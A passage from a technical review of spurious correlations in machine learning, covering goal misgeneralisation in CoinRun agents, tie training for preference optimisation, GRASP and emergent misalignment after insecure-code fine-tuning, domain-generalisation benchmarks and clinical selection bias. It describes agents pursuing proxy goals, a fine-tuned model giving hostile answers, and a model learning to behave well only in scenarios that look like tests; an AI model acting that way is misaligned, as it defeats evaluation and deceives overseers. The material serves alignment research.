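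However, uncertainty sampling doesn't correct the model's confidence on the other half of the photographs, where background and shape agree. It selects none of these, so the model remains 96% confident in the animal that both features indicate, although that animal is correct only 75% of the time in the population. The 2,400 random labels would have lowered this confidence to 90%.

If the unlabelled photographs come from the same collector instead, the background is right in 75% of the cases where it disagrees with the shape, so each batch of labels reinforces the model's reliance on the background. The shape is right in only 25% of the requested photographs, so a new model trained on them alone would treat a cow-like shape as evidence for a camel. Requesting some labels at random avoids this reversal, but we need photographs from outside the first collection to show that the background is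 spurious.

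## Experiments on agents and language models

Agents and language models usually learn from pooled data that isn't divided into environments. Lin and colleagues proved that inputs and labels alone can't identify the invariant features in such data, so any method that succeeds needs another source of information.

### CoinRun

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generates a different layout for each level, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end. Going to the coin and going to the right-hand end therefore earned the same reward in every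 training level.

When the experimenters put the coin at random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its reward specified. The coin still had a slight influence, since the agent missed it somewhat less often than it would have if it couldn't see the coin.

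They then trained further agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Randomising 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. In the photograph example, ERM relies on the background even though 10% of the first collector's photographs contradict it, because an animal's shape is right only 75% of the time. The coin always gives the reward, so a few random levels are enough to make "reach the coin" the better policy. With no such levels, the two policies earn the same reward, and the choice between them depends on which one the network learns more easily.

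Agents can learn to pursue a proxy that does not match the reward perfectly. In another game, agents earned points only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so each key let an agent open another chest. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

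### Does broad training data remove the problem?

A model is causally confused if it is wrong about what causes what. For example, if doctors give a drug to the sickest patients, a model trained on hospital records may learn that patients who receive it often die. Its predictions may be accurate, but a hospital that withheld the drug because of them would harm its patients.

The argument that large models will remain confused in this way starts from a hidden factor that affects both the input and the label. P(Y | X) then depends on how often each value of that factor occurs, and ERM learns an average over all the sources in the training data. Adding data from the deployment setting doesn't fully solve this, because the other sources still affect the average. The model's own actions may also create situations that the training data don't cover.

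The usual reply is that a correlation from one source will fail in another, so sufficiently varied data will expose it. A long input may also reveal the hidden factor, and the model can then learn a different rule for each source. Finally, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) might correct the remaining errors.

New data can stop ERM from relying on a spurious feature if they contradict that feature often enough. More photographs from the same two collectors wouldn't do so, and ERM would still rely on the background. But if we add just over 1,230 photographs from the first collector's discarded pile to the original 8,000, the background's accuracy falls from 85% to below 75% and ERM relies on the shape instead.

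In experiments from 2026, too, more training data alone was not enough to stop a model from relying on a spurious feature. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on simulated pairs of responses in which a spurious feature was correlated with the better response (*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*). When they reversed the correlation, the network chose the better response only about 25% of the time. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs did not change this.

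*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares training pairs written by the same two language models with pairs from a larger pool of models. Accuracy on the training preferences differed by about 27% between the two settings, which the paper attributes to signals specific to the two models. The pooled setting also used a judge to assess the responses, so this is indirect evidence for the effect of using a variety of models.

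These results do not show what happens in the largest models. The flat result comes from a small network, and the language models in the experiments below have about 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, except for one smaller model.

### Ties in preference training

Developers often train a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model to favour the better response by minimising

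−log σ(β θ·Δφ)

Here Δφ is the difference in features between the preferred and the rejected response, θ is the change in the weights on those features, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Moya and colleagues analyse a linear model in which β θ·Δφ stays close to zero. With unlimited data, the weights then satisfy

E[Δφ Δφᵀ] θ = (2/β) E[Δφ]

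They find that a spurious feature can gain weight because it is more common in preferred responses, which they call mean bias, or because it is correlated with a feature that matters, which they call leakage.

Suppose the features are quality and length. Let both differences have a mean square of 1 and an average product of 0.5, and let preferred responses be better by 0.6 on average. In units of 2/β, the solution is

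weight on length = (average length difference − 0.3) / 0.75

If preferred responses are longer by 0.5 on average, the model gives length a weight of 0.27 and quality a weight of 0.47. Length still leaks into the model when there is no average difference in length. Its weight is then −0.40, so the model penalises long answers.

Under the theorem, the spurious weight is "generically" non-zero, meaning that it is zero only in exact coincidences. One important coincidence occurs when people judge only by quality and the length difference is on average proportional to the quality difference. Preferred responses are then longer by exactly 0.3, and length gets no weight. As with the collector who couldn't tell the species, this requires perfect access to the feature that matters. A real model measures quality imperfectly, so length can still help it predict which response people preferred.

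Tie training is Moya and colleagues' remedy, and it leaves the DPO loss unchanged:

1. Collect pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in other respects.
2. Mark one response in each pair as the winner at random.
3. Add these pairs to the ordinary preference data and train as usual.

Random labels work because a confident wrong prediction changes the model more than a confident correct one, as in Barsbey and colleagues' account of large learning rates. The two labels are equally likely, so on average the model moves towards giving them equal probability. If a quarter of the training pairs in the earlier example are ties whose lengths differ by 2 in either direction, the weight on length falls from 0.27 to 0.10 and the weight on quality rises from 0.47 to 0.55.

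The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, which had to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Other details, such as building age and lobby size, had a correlation of 0.99 with the hotel's value in training. The table includes a comparison from an accompanying post, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, in which the ties differed little in their spurious details.

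| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ strongly | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models with ties had more training data in total, but both kinds of tie added the same amount. The ten-point difference between the two kinds in the last column must therefore come from the content of the ties.

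In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) chose the ties where a model trained on ordinary pairs most strongly preferred one option, since these reveal most about what the model wrongly relies on. With 500 ties chosen this way, the same Llama model reached 92.1% on hotels with the correlation reversed, against 74.6% with 500 random ties. They also added emojis to real answers from a safety dataset, so that the emojis usually marked the safe answer in training. The gain there was smaller, from 59.3% to 68.4%.

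Constructing the ties is the hard part of tie training. In the emoji task, deleting the emojis from an answer leaves its content unchanged, so the original and the edited version are a reliable tie. But for flattery or apparent competence, someone has to judge that two different answers are equally good. If the judges are impressed by length, they will rate a long, mediocre answer equal to a short, good one, and training the model to be indifferent between the two will teach it to trade quality for length. The accompanying post acknowledges that tie training can't make a model better than the best judgement available.

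The mathematical guarantee also assumes that training changes the model only slightly. A feature that never differs within a tied pair keeps its weight. Training on ties may also reduce performance. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that tied pairs can make a model worse at translation and summarisation, and that versions of DPO with an explicit probability for a tie avoid this. The hotel task, where ties barely reduce performance, may therefore be an easy case.

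*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) instead adds pairs whose style bias is calibrated to cancel the bias in the original pairs. This removes mean bias but not leakage. For example, length had a weight of −0.40 even with no average difference in length. The paper therefore relies on limiting the amount of training. Random labels don't need calibration, but they only dilute the effect of the original pairs' bias.

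### Finding a spurious factor during fine-tuning

Broad pretraining doesn't protect a model from the effects of later fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code, and it then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on the same code with an educational framing did not have this effect. This difference supports part of the case for large models, since the model evidently used the context to interpret the code, but the context also determined what the model learned beyond how to write code.

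Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, attribute this to a spurious correlation that the curator introduced. The instructions for producing the dataset specified hidden vulnerabilities from a malicious author, so every example combined the task with a malicious persona. Fine-tuning made that persona more likely on every prompt, including those unrelated to code.

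Their method, GRASP, looks for the persona in the changes that fine-tuning makes to the model's weights. Each training example pushes the weights in some direction, and they treat this push as the sum of a task part and a spurious part. They make three assumptions:

- **Coherence.** The spurious factor pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, though with varying strength.
- **Complexity.** The task has many components, so its average push is spread about evenly over many directions.
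- **Surprise.** The average spurious push is much larger than the average task push, because the pretrained model did not expect this factor to accompany this task. It is also much larger than the noise that remains after averaging over the examples.

If these hold, the strongest single direction in the weight changes should be close to the spurious one. Let R be the size of the average spurious push divided by that of the task push, and r the number of directions over which the task is spread. With enough examples, the match between the two directions, where 1 is perfect, is at least

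1 − 2 / (R√r)

The match is at least 0.9 for R = 5 and r = 16, but for R = 1 and r = 4 the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. More data reduce the noise but don't change this term.

GRASP works in three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, using LoRA, a common technique that learns a small correction to each of many weight matrices.
2. Find the strongest direction in each correction by singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate directions ordered by strength.
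3. Discard the corrections and fine-tune again from the pretrained model, subtracting from each update the part that lies along the direction found in stage 2.

The pretrained model keeps any information it already had about the factor, and GRASP only prevents the model from relying more on the factor. Methods that delete the factor from the model's internal activations can also delete information needed for the task.

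Gilligan-Lee and colleagues repeated the insecure-code experiment on a coding model with 32 billion parameters, collecting 100 answers to each of eight general questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, 59.1% of the answers were misaligned, or 4.0% once incoherent answers were excluded. With GRASP, no answers were misaligned by either measure, and the model still wrote vulnerable code, its intended task, in 92.3% of cases, compared with 93.9% without GRASP. A variant that used labelled examples to find the direction did well at first, but misalignment rose to 9.8% after a second pass through the data.

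The second test used bad medical advice and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. Misaligned answers to the general questions fell from 2.5% to 0.6%, or from about 20 answers to 5, with no drop in performance on the medical task. These counts are too small to estimate the reduction precisely.

The third test is the closest to selection in the ordinary sense. Its training data consisted of 2,385 right-leaning and 1,022 neutral Reddit posts about personal finance, with left-leaning posts excluded. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same Qwen model raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while with GRASP it rose only to 0.397. Training on this dataset also made the model's financial advice worse, but less so with GRASP. The quality score fell from 1.69 out of 5 to 0.99 with GRASP and to 0.77 without it.

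They chose these datasets because the assumptions plausibly hold for them. The coherence assumption would fail if a dataset mixed several unrelated biases, although a version of the method can remove more than one direction. The complexity assumption would fail for a narrow task, such as always answering in a fixed format, because the strongest direction might then represent the task.

The surprise assumption is the most restrictive. A model pretrained on ordinary photographs already associates cows with grass, so a fine-tuning set with the same pattern would not count as surprising. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the guarantee does not cover natural correlations. But a natural correlation can fail to hold in a new environment, and the algorithm removes the strongest direction whether or not the guarantee applies. They recommend inspecting that direction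 before deciding whether to remove it.

### Fine-tuning with a hidden cause that shifts

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, also use the pretrained model as a substitute for a second environment. They consider a hidden factor U that affects both a text X and its label Y. If the way U affects the text changes, P(U | X) changes, and so does

P(Y | X) = Σᵤ P(Y | X, U = u) × P(U = u | X)

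For example, most reviews that mention Amazon may be positive in training and negative later. Their target is the interventional distribution P(Y | do(X)), which doesn't depend on how U usually affects the text. The method, causal fine-tuning, has four steps:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the pretrained model and fine-tune another, which gives two representations of each text.
2. Learn features C that come out the same from both representations, with a penalty that stops them from becoming constant.
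3. Learn surface features Φ from the model's first layer, which mainly encodes individual words.
4. Predict the label from C and Φ, but replace each text's Φ with those of other texts in the batch, and average over 20 such replacements.

The last step prevents a text's own surface cues from determining its label. It is valid only if surface features affect the label through C alone. The method also assumes that the shift doesn't affect C or its relation to the label. If the pretrained model already contains the same spurious association, both representations will share it, so C will include it, much as GRASP misses a correlation that the pretrained model already predicts.

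The experiments used BERT, a language model from 2018, to classify the sentiment of Amazon and Yelp reviews. In one experiment, a string naming the website agreed with the label in 90% of training examples. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, as this agreement falls. Weight averaging is a general technique that averages the model's weights over several points in training.

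| Agreement in the test data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weight averaging | Causal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.4 | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| 50% | 64.8 | 69.6 | 70.1 |
| 10% | 37.8 | 47.4 | 49.2 |

Causal fine-tuning clearly beats ordinary fine-tuning, but weight averaging, which uses no causal model, achieves most of the same gain. When common words such as "the" carried the spurious signal instead, weight averaging beat causal fine-tuning at 10% agreement, scoring 62.9 against 58.4 on Yelp. Causal fine-tuning was slightly ahead only after Yu and colleagues strengthened the signal. When they gave it two identical representations, its score at 10% agreement fell to 37.2, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning. This confirms that its gain comes from the difference between the two representations.

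With enough training data, ordinary and causal fine-tuning had indistinguishable scores on one task. This somewhat supports the view that data can replace causal structure, but it doesn't show that either model stopped using the spurious cue.

### Broadening alignment training data

Alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, mostly uses examples from chat and simple tasks. One proposal is to add examples of rare but more important decisions, such as whether to evade human control or how to reason about one's own goals, and to vary the setting, wording and length of the examples. If only a small share of the data has to change, as in CoinRun, this could take little extra work.

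The main objection is that nobody knows which dimensions to broaden. The difference in lighting between two photographs is easy to define, but there is no agreed way to measure how far apart two conversations are, or to list the ways they can differ. In CoinRun, for example, the levels already varied in layout and obstacles, but none of that variety helped while the coin stayed in place.

Training data can vary a spurious feature too little to stop agents from relying on it. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

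Ties are a partial solution because the developer doesn't have to name the spurious features. The developer could ask a language model to change a response in many ways without changing its quality, check the result, and treat the two versions as a tie. In a linear model, each exact tie removes at most one dimension from the space of possible weights, so removing d independent spurious features takes at least d ties. Invariant risk minimisation has a similar counting condition, but pairs of responses are much easier to collect than environments. The two responses in a pair must still differ in the spurious features being removed. If every rewritten answer keeps the same confident tone, the ties won't reduce the model's reliance on tone.

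Broader data can also introduce a new spurious feature. A scenario in which a model could escape its developers' control may look artificial, and the model may learn to recognise it as a test. If all such scenarios in training look like tests, the rules "behave well" and "behave well when this looks like a test" fit the data equally well, just as "reach the coin" and "go to the end" did. Separating the two rules would take scenarios that the model can't distinguish from real use, because more scenarios that look like tests would fit both.

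## Evidence from benchmarks and clinical data

In ordinary image collections and hospital records, unlike in controlled experiments, researchers don't know in advance which features are invariant. They can only compare methods with one another and with ordinary training (ERM), and the results depend heavily on how they tune the methods and which test examples they average over.

### DomainBed

Early papers on domain generalisation used different networks, datasets and tuning, which made their results hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) therefore introduced DomainBed, a testbed with seven image datasets and nine algorithms, including ERM, IRM, DANN and CORAL. Two of the datasets are versions of the MNIST digits, one coloured and the other rotated. In the other five, the environments are photo collections (VLCS), camera-trap sites (Terra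 Incognita) or image styles such as photographs and sketches (PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet).

They withheld each environment in turn for testing and trained on the rest. For every algorithm and test environment, they tried 20 random settings of the hyperparameters (choices made before training, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight). They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

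When they chose the settings on data from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets, compared with 67.2% for the best alternative, CORAL, and 65.5% for the worst, group DRO. On four datasets, ERM also beat the best results they had found in the literature, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They attribute this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, and add that other methods might benefit from the same improvements.

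Most of these datasets contain few spurious features for an invariance penalty to remove. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the environment changes how images relate to labels only in Colored MNIST. A sketch of a dog looks different from a photograph of one, but drawing style probably reveals little about which animal it shows. A penalty can then lower accuracy without removing anything spurious. On DomainNet, IRM scored 35.7% and ERM 41.2%.

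### Why the validation data decide the result

DomainBed has three rules for choosing hyperparameters, and each uses different validation data. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent.

| Validation data | ERM, all datasets | Best method, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
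| One training environment at a time, left out of training | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Images from the test environment | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM beats ERM by almost 12 points or not at all, depending on how the model is selected. When colour agrees with the label for 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in the other, a network that follows colour scores 85% on validation images from those environments, while one that follows the digit scores 75%. Selecting the model with the highest accuracy on these images therefore rejects any IRM settings that produce a network that uses the digit.

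Choosing settings by accuracy on a left-out training environment also fails when there are only three environments, although it seems closer to testing on a new environment. Each trial network then trains on a single environment and learns to follow colour. If colour predicts the opposite label in the left-out environment, the network scores 10% or 20%, whereas a network that has learned nothing scores 50%. This rule may therefore favour settings under which the network hardly learns, which would explain why ERM's accuracy drops to 34.2%.

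Choosing hyperparameters on the test environment avoids both problems, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject it for benchmarking because it requires access to that environment. They argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its hyperparameters, because that choice also relies on an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data.

Later comparisons mostly agree with DomainBed. WILDS, a 2021 benchmark, has seven real-world datasets, including satellite images and tumour slides. Its developers tested IRM and a version of CORAL, and neither improved on ERM on any dataset, according to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud et al., 2021). On the tumour slides, both were more than ten points worse than ERM. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen,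 Zhang et al., 2025) notes that a 2023 comparison also found no method that consistently beat ERM. This would be expected if each method enforces one fixed constraint and the datasets differ in causal structure.

Newer methods have shown gains, but these depend on the strength of the baseline. On PACS, Li and colleagues' method scored 83.4% and their version of ERM scored 78.0%, but ERM had already reached 85.7% in DomainBed. This doesn't show that the newer method is worse, because the two studies may have used different networks, but a method that beats one version of ERM may not beat a better-tuned one.

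### Accuracy on the line

If specialised methods rarely help, a user might simply choose the model that is most accurate on data from the training distribution. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that this is often a good choice. Across many models with different architectures and hyperparameters, accuracy on new distributions was strongly correlated with accuracy on the training distribution. The tests covered variants of two standard image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as well as satellite images and camera-trap photographs.

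The line appears after a transformation of both accuracies:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data)

Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and *a* is the same for every model. The line helps to rank models, but as Baek, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Agreement-on-the-line*, using it to find a model's accuracy on new data requires labels for some of those data.

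Researchers have often inferred from this pattern that harmful spurious features are rare in practice. In the cow and camel example, such a feature would produce a line that slopes down. If models follow the background on some photographs and the animal's shape on the others, then as they follow the background more often, their accuracy rises from 75% towards 90% on the first collector's photographs and falls from 75% towards 10% on the discarded pile.

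However, a real test set may mix both kinds of photograph. If less than 3/16 of it (about 19%) comes from the discarded pile and the rest resembles the kept photographs, following the background still raises accuracy on the whole test set. With a 15% share, for example, following the background gives 78% accuracy and following the shape gives 75%. The line then slopes up, even though the better models do much worse on the photographs from the discarded pile.

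### How OODSelect finds hidden subsets

Salaudeen and colleagues looked for such subsets in existing benchmarks with a method called OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data, and measure their accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution.
2. Record which of the new examples each model classifies correctly.
3. For a chosen subset size, search for the subset on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with accuracy on familiar data.
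4. Recalculate the correlation with models that played no part in the search.

There are too many subsets to try each one, so the search gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to reduce the correlation. A penalty keeps the sum of the weights near the chosen subset size.

The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower, which is the threshold they use for a negative relation.

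| Dataset | Test examples | Largest such subset | Share | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, with or without a finding | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Tumour slides, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Tumour slides, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
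| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

In Terra Incognita, the correlation is 0.89 over the whole test set and −0.77 over a subset of 1,000 photographs. For the chest X-rays, it is 0.86 over the whole set and −0.60 over a subset of 55,000 images. PACS has only a small subset with a negative correlation, which suggests that a spurious feature misleads the better models on few of its sketches.

The images in each subset also share recognisable features. In the camera-trap data, the selected bobcats tend to be partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while those left out are centred and in daylight, like the training examples. In the X-ray data, models that were better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. The X-ray subset differs only modestly from the full set, though, since one category of pleural findings made up 68% of the subset and 61% of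 the full set.

### Does the search bias the result?

OODSelect chooses examples that produce a low correlation, so a low correlation on the models used in the search is weak evidence. Testing on other models guards against this, because if more accurate models did better on every kind of example, a subset whose correlation was negative by chance would have a positive correlation on new models. Random subsets had strongly positive correlations, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had correlations near zero, so neither a smaller sample nor general difficulty explains the result.

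However, the search and the test use the same examples, so the result has been shown only for these photographs and patients. Showing that it extends to new patients would require defining the group in advance, for example as patients with pleural conditions, and checking it on X-rays not used in the search.

The correlations in the table are also easy to misread, because they measure how consistently accuracy falls from weaker to stronger models, not how far it falls. Suppose every model classifies 900 images correctly, and on 100 others accuracy falls from 60% for the weakest model to 40% for the strongest. Overall accuracy then falls only from 96% to 94%, and the correlation can be close to −1 although nine tenths of the images are unaffected. MIT LIDS, in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, describes some of the best models at the first hospital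 as the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. That may be true of average accuracy over those patients, but it doesn't mean that three quarters of the patients would be better off with a weaker model.

Wrong labels can produce the same pattern as spurious features. With two classes, a model with 80% accuracy on correctly labelled images will have 20% accuracy on similar images with reversed labels, and a better model will have lower accuracy on them. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that the most misclassified examples have a correlation near zero. This shows that their method finds different examples, but not that all of those examples are labelled correctly.

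Salaudeen and colleagues' evidence shows that a positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy doesn't rule out harmful features, but it doesn't establish how common such features are. They write in the preprint's abstract that the correlation is "often" an artefact of mixing examples, but in the conference version only that it "can be" one.

### Hospitals as environments

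Patients enter medical data because someone referred, tested or admitted them, so clinical records are a natural place to test methods against selection. Zhang and colleagues compared ERM with seven alternatives on two clinical datasets. The first covered 30,680 intensive-care patients from four US regions, and the task was to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. They trained on three regions and tested on the South. The second combined chest X-rays from four sources. They trained on about 441,000 images from two American collections and tested on 99,934 images from a hospital outside the United States.

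They also created a sampling bias in the intensive-care data by dropping patients according to sex and outcome. In the resulting Midwest sample, 80% of men and 5% of women died, compared with 10% of men and 50% of women in the South sample. This selection rule is the same kind as the photograph collector's, with sex in place of the background.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The models used the settings that performed best on data from the training environments.

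| Task | ERM | Best alternative | ERM trained on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, original sample | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.852 |
| Pneumonia on X-rays, original sample | 0.718 | 0.756 | 0.841 |
| Death, biased sample, model not told the sex | 0.766 | 0.782 | 0.886 |
| Death, biased sample, model told the sex | 0.652 | 0.657 | 0.896 |

In the original intensive-care data, a model trained on data from the other regions did at least as well in the South as a model trained there, so there was no loss to recover. For pneumonia, the loss was large. CORAL recovered about a third of it, but ERM's results varied by 0.053 between runs, and CORAL did slightly worse than ERM at predicting eight X-ray findings at once.

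With the biased samples, none of the alternatives to ERM clearly outperformed it. Withholding the patient's sex helped far more than any of them. Few methods reduced the difference in detection rates between men and women, and those that did performed much worse overall. Zhang and colleagues conclude that domain-generalisation methods can't overcome spurious correlations that come from subsampling.

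That conclusion is too broad. The sampling rule varies the share of deaths from 32% to 45% across the training regions. Under such selection, even a good sign of severe illness violates both independence and sufficiency. The appropriate criterion is separation, which compares patients with the same outcome. None of the seven alternatives enforces separation, so the experiment shows that popular methods fail under a realistic selection rule but does not test the most suitable kind of method.

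Another of their experiments confirms that the choice of validation data matters. They gave the model an extra feature, a copy of the outcome that was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the training regions and 90% in the test region. When they chose settings using the training regions, ERM had an AUROC of 0.305 and the best alternative method 0.400. When they instead used a separate group of patients for whom the copy was wrong half the time, ERM reached 0.678 and the best alternative 0.733. Changing the validation data therefore raised ERM's AUROC by 0.37, about four times the gain from switching to the best alternative method with the original validation data.

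### When a patient's age affects the disease

Withholding sex helped because its link to death came from the sampling. But withholding a characteristic that affects the disease, such as age, can make a model less reliable. Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) examine this case in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*. In their main setting, age affects both the disease and the test result, the disease affects the test result, and only the age distribution changes between populations.

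Suppose 10% of younger and 40% of older patients have a heart condition, and a certain sign appears on the electrocardiogram (ECG) of 80% of those with the condition and 20% of those without. A younger patient with the sign then has a 31% chance of having the condition, and an older patient 73%. These two figures stay the same whatever the share of older patients. A model that doesn't know the patient's age should put the chance at 46% if a quarter of patients are older, but at 70% if nine in ten are. A representation that is independent of age has the same problem, because the share of patients with the condition changes with the age distribution.

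Blaas and colleagues simulated three cases:

- A high reading indicated disease in one group and health in the other. A model without the group variable did worse than chance once the second group's share had risen from 40% in training to more than 80%. A model with the variable lost nothing compared with one trained on the new population.
- The disease affected the reading much more than the group did. Both models then performed almost equally well in every population.
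- The group variable had only a spurious link to the disease, and that link changed. Neither model was reliable, and a method that enforced invariance was slightly better than the model without the variable.

The real data were 21,837 ECG recordings from 18,885 patients. The age shift was artificial, created by resampling the test set to raise the share of patients over 74 from 25% to as much as 90%. Adding age to the model gave small and inconsistent improvements across four groups of heart abnormalities and did not reduce the AUROC. The theory is sound, but this experiment gives little evidence that ignoring age causes serious errors in ECG diagnosis. This may be partly because the ECG already contains much of the information about age, since a model could explain 64% of the variation in age from the recording alone.

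### Bounding the error in the wider population

*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* gives a method for estimating how badly a model trained on one hospital's patients could perform in the general population, before it is used there and when population data are incomplete. It divides the causes of selection into two groups. The variables K, such as age and income, have a known joint distribution in the population, for example from a census. The variables H, such as disability, appear in the hospital's records, but only their averages and variances are known for the population.

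Write x for the model's inputs and y for the outcome. The bound is the average loss on the hospital's patients after each patient receives the weight

[P(K) / P(K | S = 1)] × [maxₕ P(x, y | K, H = h, S = 1) / P(x, y | K, S = 1)]

The first ratio is ordinary reweighting, which restores the population's mix of ages and incomes. The second is a worst case over H. For each combination of inputs and outcome, it uses the value of H for which that combination is most common.

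Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of insured and 30% of uninsured patients, and 80% of the hospital's patients have insurance. The error in the hospital is 14%. If insurance is the only cause of selection and we treat all errors as one kind of case, the bound is 30%, which is the error in a population where nobody has insurance. With many kinds of case, the bound can be higher, because the calculation may use an insured share of 0% for one kind of error and 100% for another.

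The two most important assumptions are that patients with the same K and H have the same chance of selection whatever their inputs and outcome, and that every kind of person in the population has some chance of entering the data. The user also has to know which variables belong in H. A search procedure proposes them by fitting a selection model whose weights reproduce the population's known averages or variances.

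Most of the evidence comes from simulated selection. The population was 255,612 participants in All of Us, a large American health database, and the simulation selected some of them by characteristics such as income and insurance. The upper bound on the loss was at or above the true loss in 97% of the tests, compared with 82% for the next best method. It exceeded the true log loss by 0.06 on average, and by no more than 0.17 in 95% of the tests.

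The comparison with other methods favours the bound because the alternatives estimate the loss itself. An unbiased estimate would fall below the true loss about half the time, so an estimate isn't bad just because it reaches the true loss less often than the bound does. Making the bound cautious also makes its weights unstable. Their design effect was about 26, so 26,000 weighted patients give roughly as much precision as 1,000 unweighted ones.

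The test with real selection used MIMIC-IV, the records of more than 200,000 emergency patients at one Boston hospital, with All of Us as the population. For high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the bound was close to the actual increase in loss, and closer than the alternatives. The predicted increase for death in hospital could not be checked because All of Us lacks some of the necessary variables. Two successful checks are encouraging but limited evidence. All of Us is also a selected sample, because people join it voluntarily. Severe illness may both bring people to hospital and raise their risk of death, in which case the first assumption holds only if the recorded variables capture that severity.

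### Tests that only some patients receive

Selection can also occur within a hospital, when doctors order a test for only some patients. Heckman-type corrections deal with missing outcomes, whereas Delord (2026), in *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability*, considers the case where every patient's outcome is known but some patients lack a value for one predictor.

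Lactate is a substance in the blood that rises when tissues get too little oxygen. Doctors in intensive care measure it when they suspect circulatory failure or a severe infection. In a public dataset of 11,362 stays, they measured it within 24 hours in 5,752, about half. Of the patients with a measurement, 18.4% died in hospital, compared with 10.3% of the others.

Delord fitted a model without lactate to the measured patients, using routine data such as age, heart rate and level of consciousness. It predicted that 12.3% of the unmeasured patients would die. The routine data therefore explain most of the difference between the groups, but the model still overestimated the risk by 1.95 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 3.17). Doctors evidently responded to signs of illness that the model did not include. Even among patients with similar routine data, those on a ventilator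 or with a blood-gas test were more likely to have their lactate measured.

A common remedy is to fill in the missing lactate values with ones typical of measured patients with similar routine data, and then apply a model that includes lactate. This can't remove the error. With X for the routine data, Z for lactate and S = 1 for a measured patient,

Σ_z P(death | X, Z = z, S = 1) × P(Z = z | X, S = 1) = P(death | X, S = 1)

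The left side is the average prediction with filled-in values, and the right side is the prediction of the model without lactate. In the real data, the model with filled-in values overestimated the risk by 2.00 points. This figure must equal 1.95 apart from errors in modelling lactate, so their agreement isn't independent evidence for the theory.

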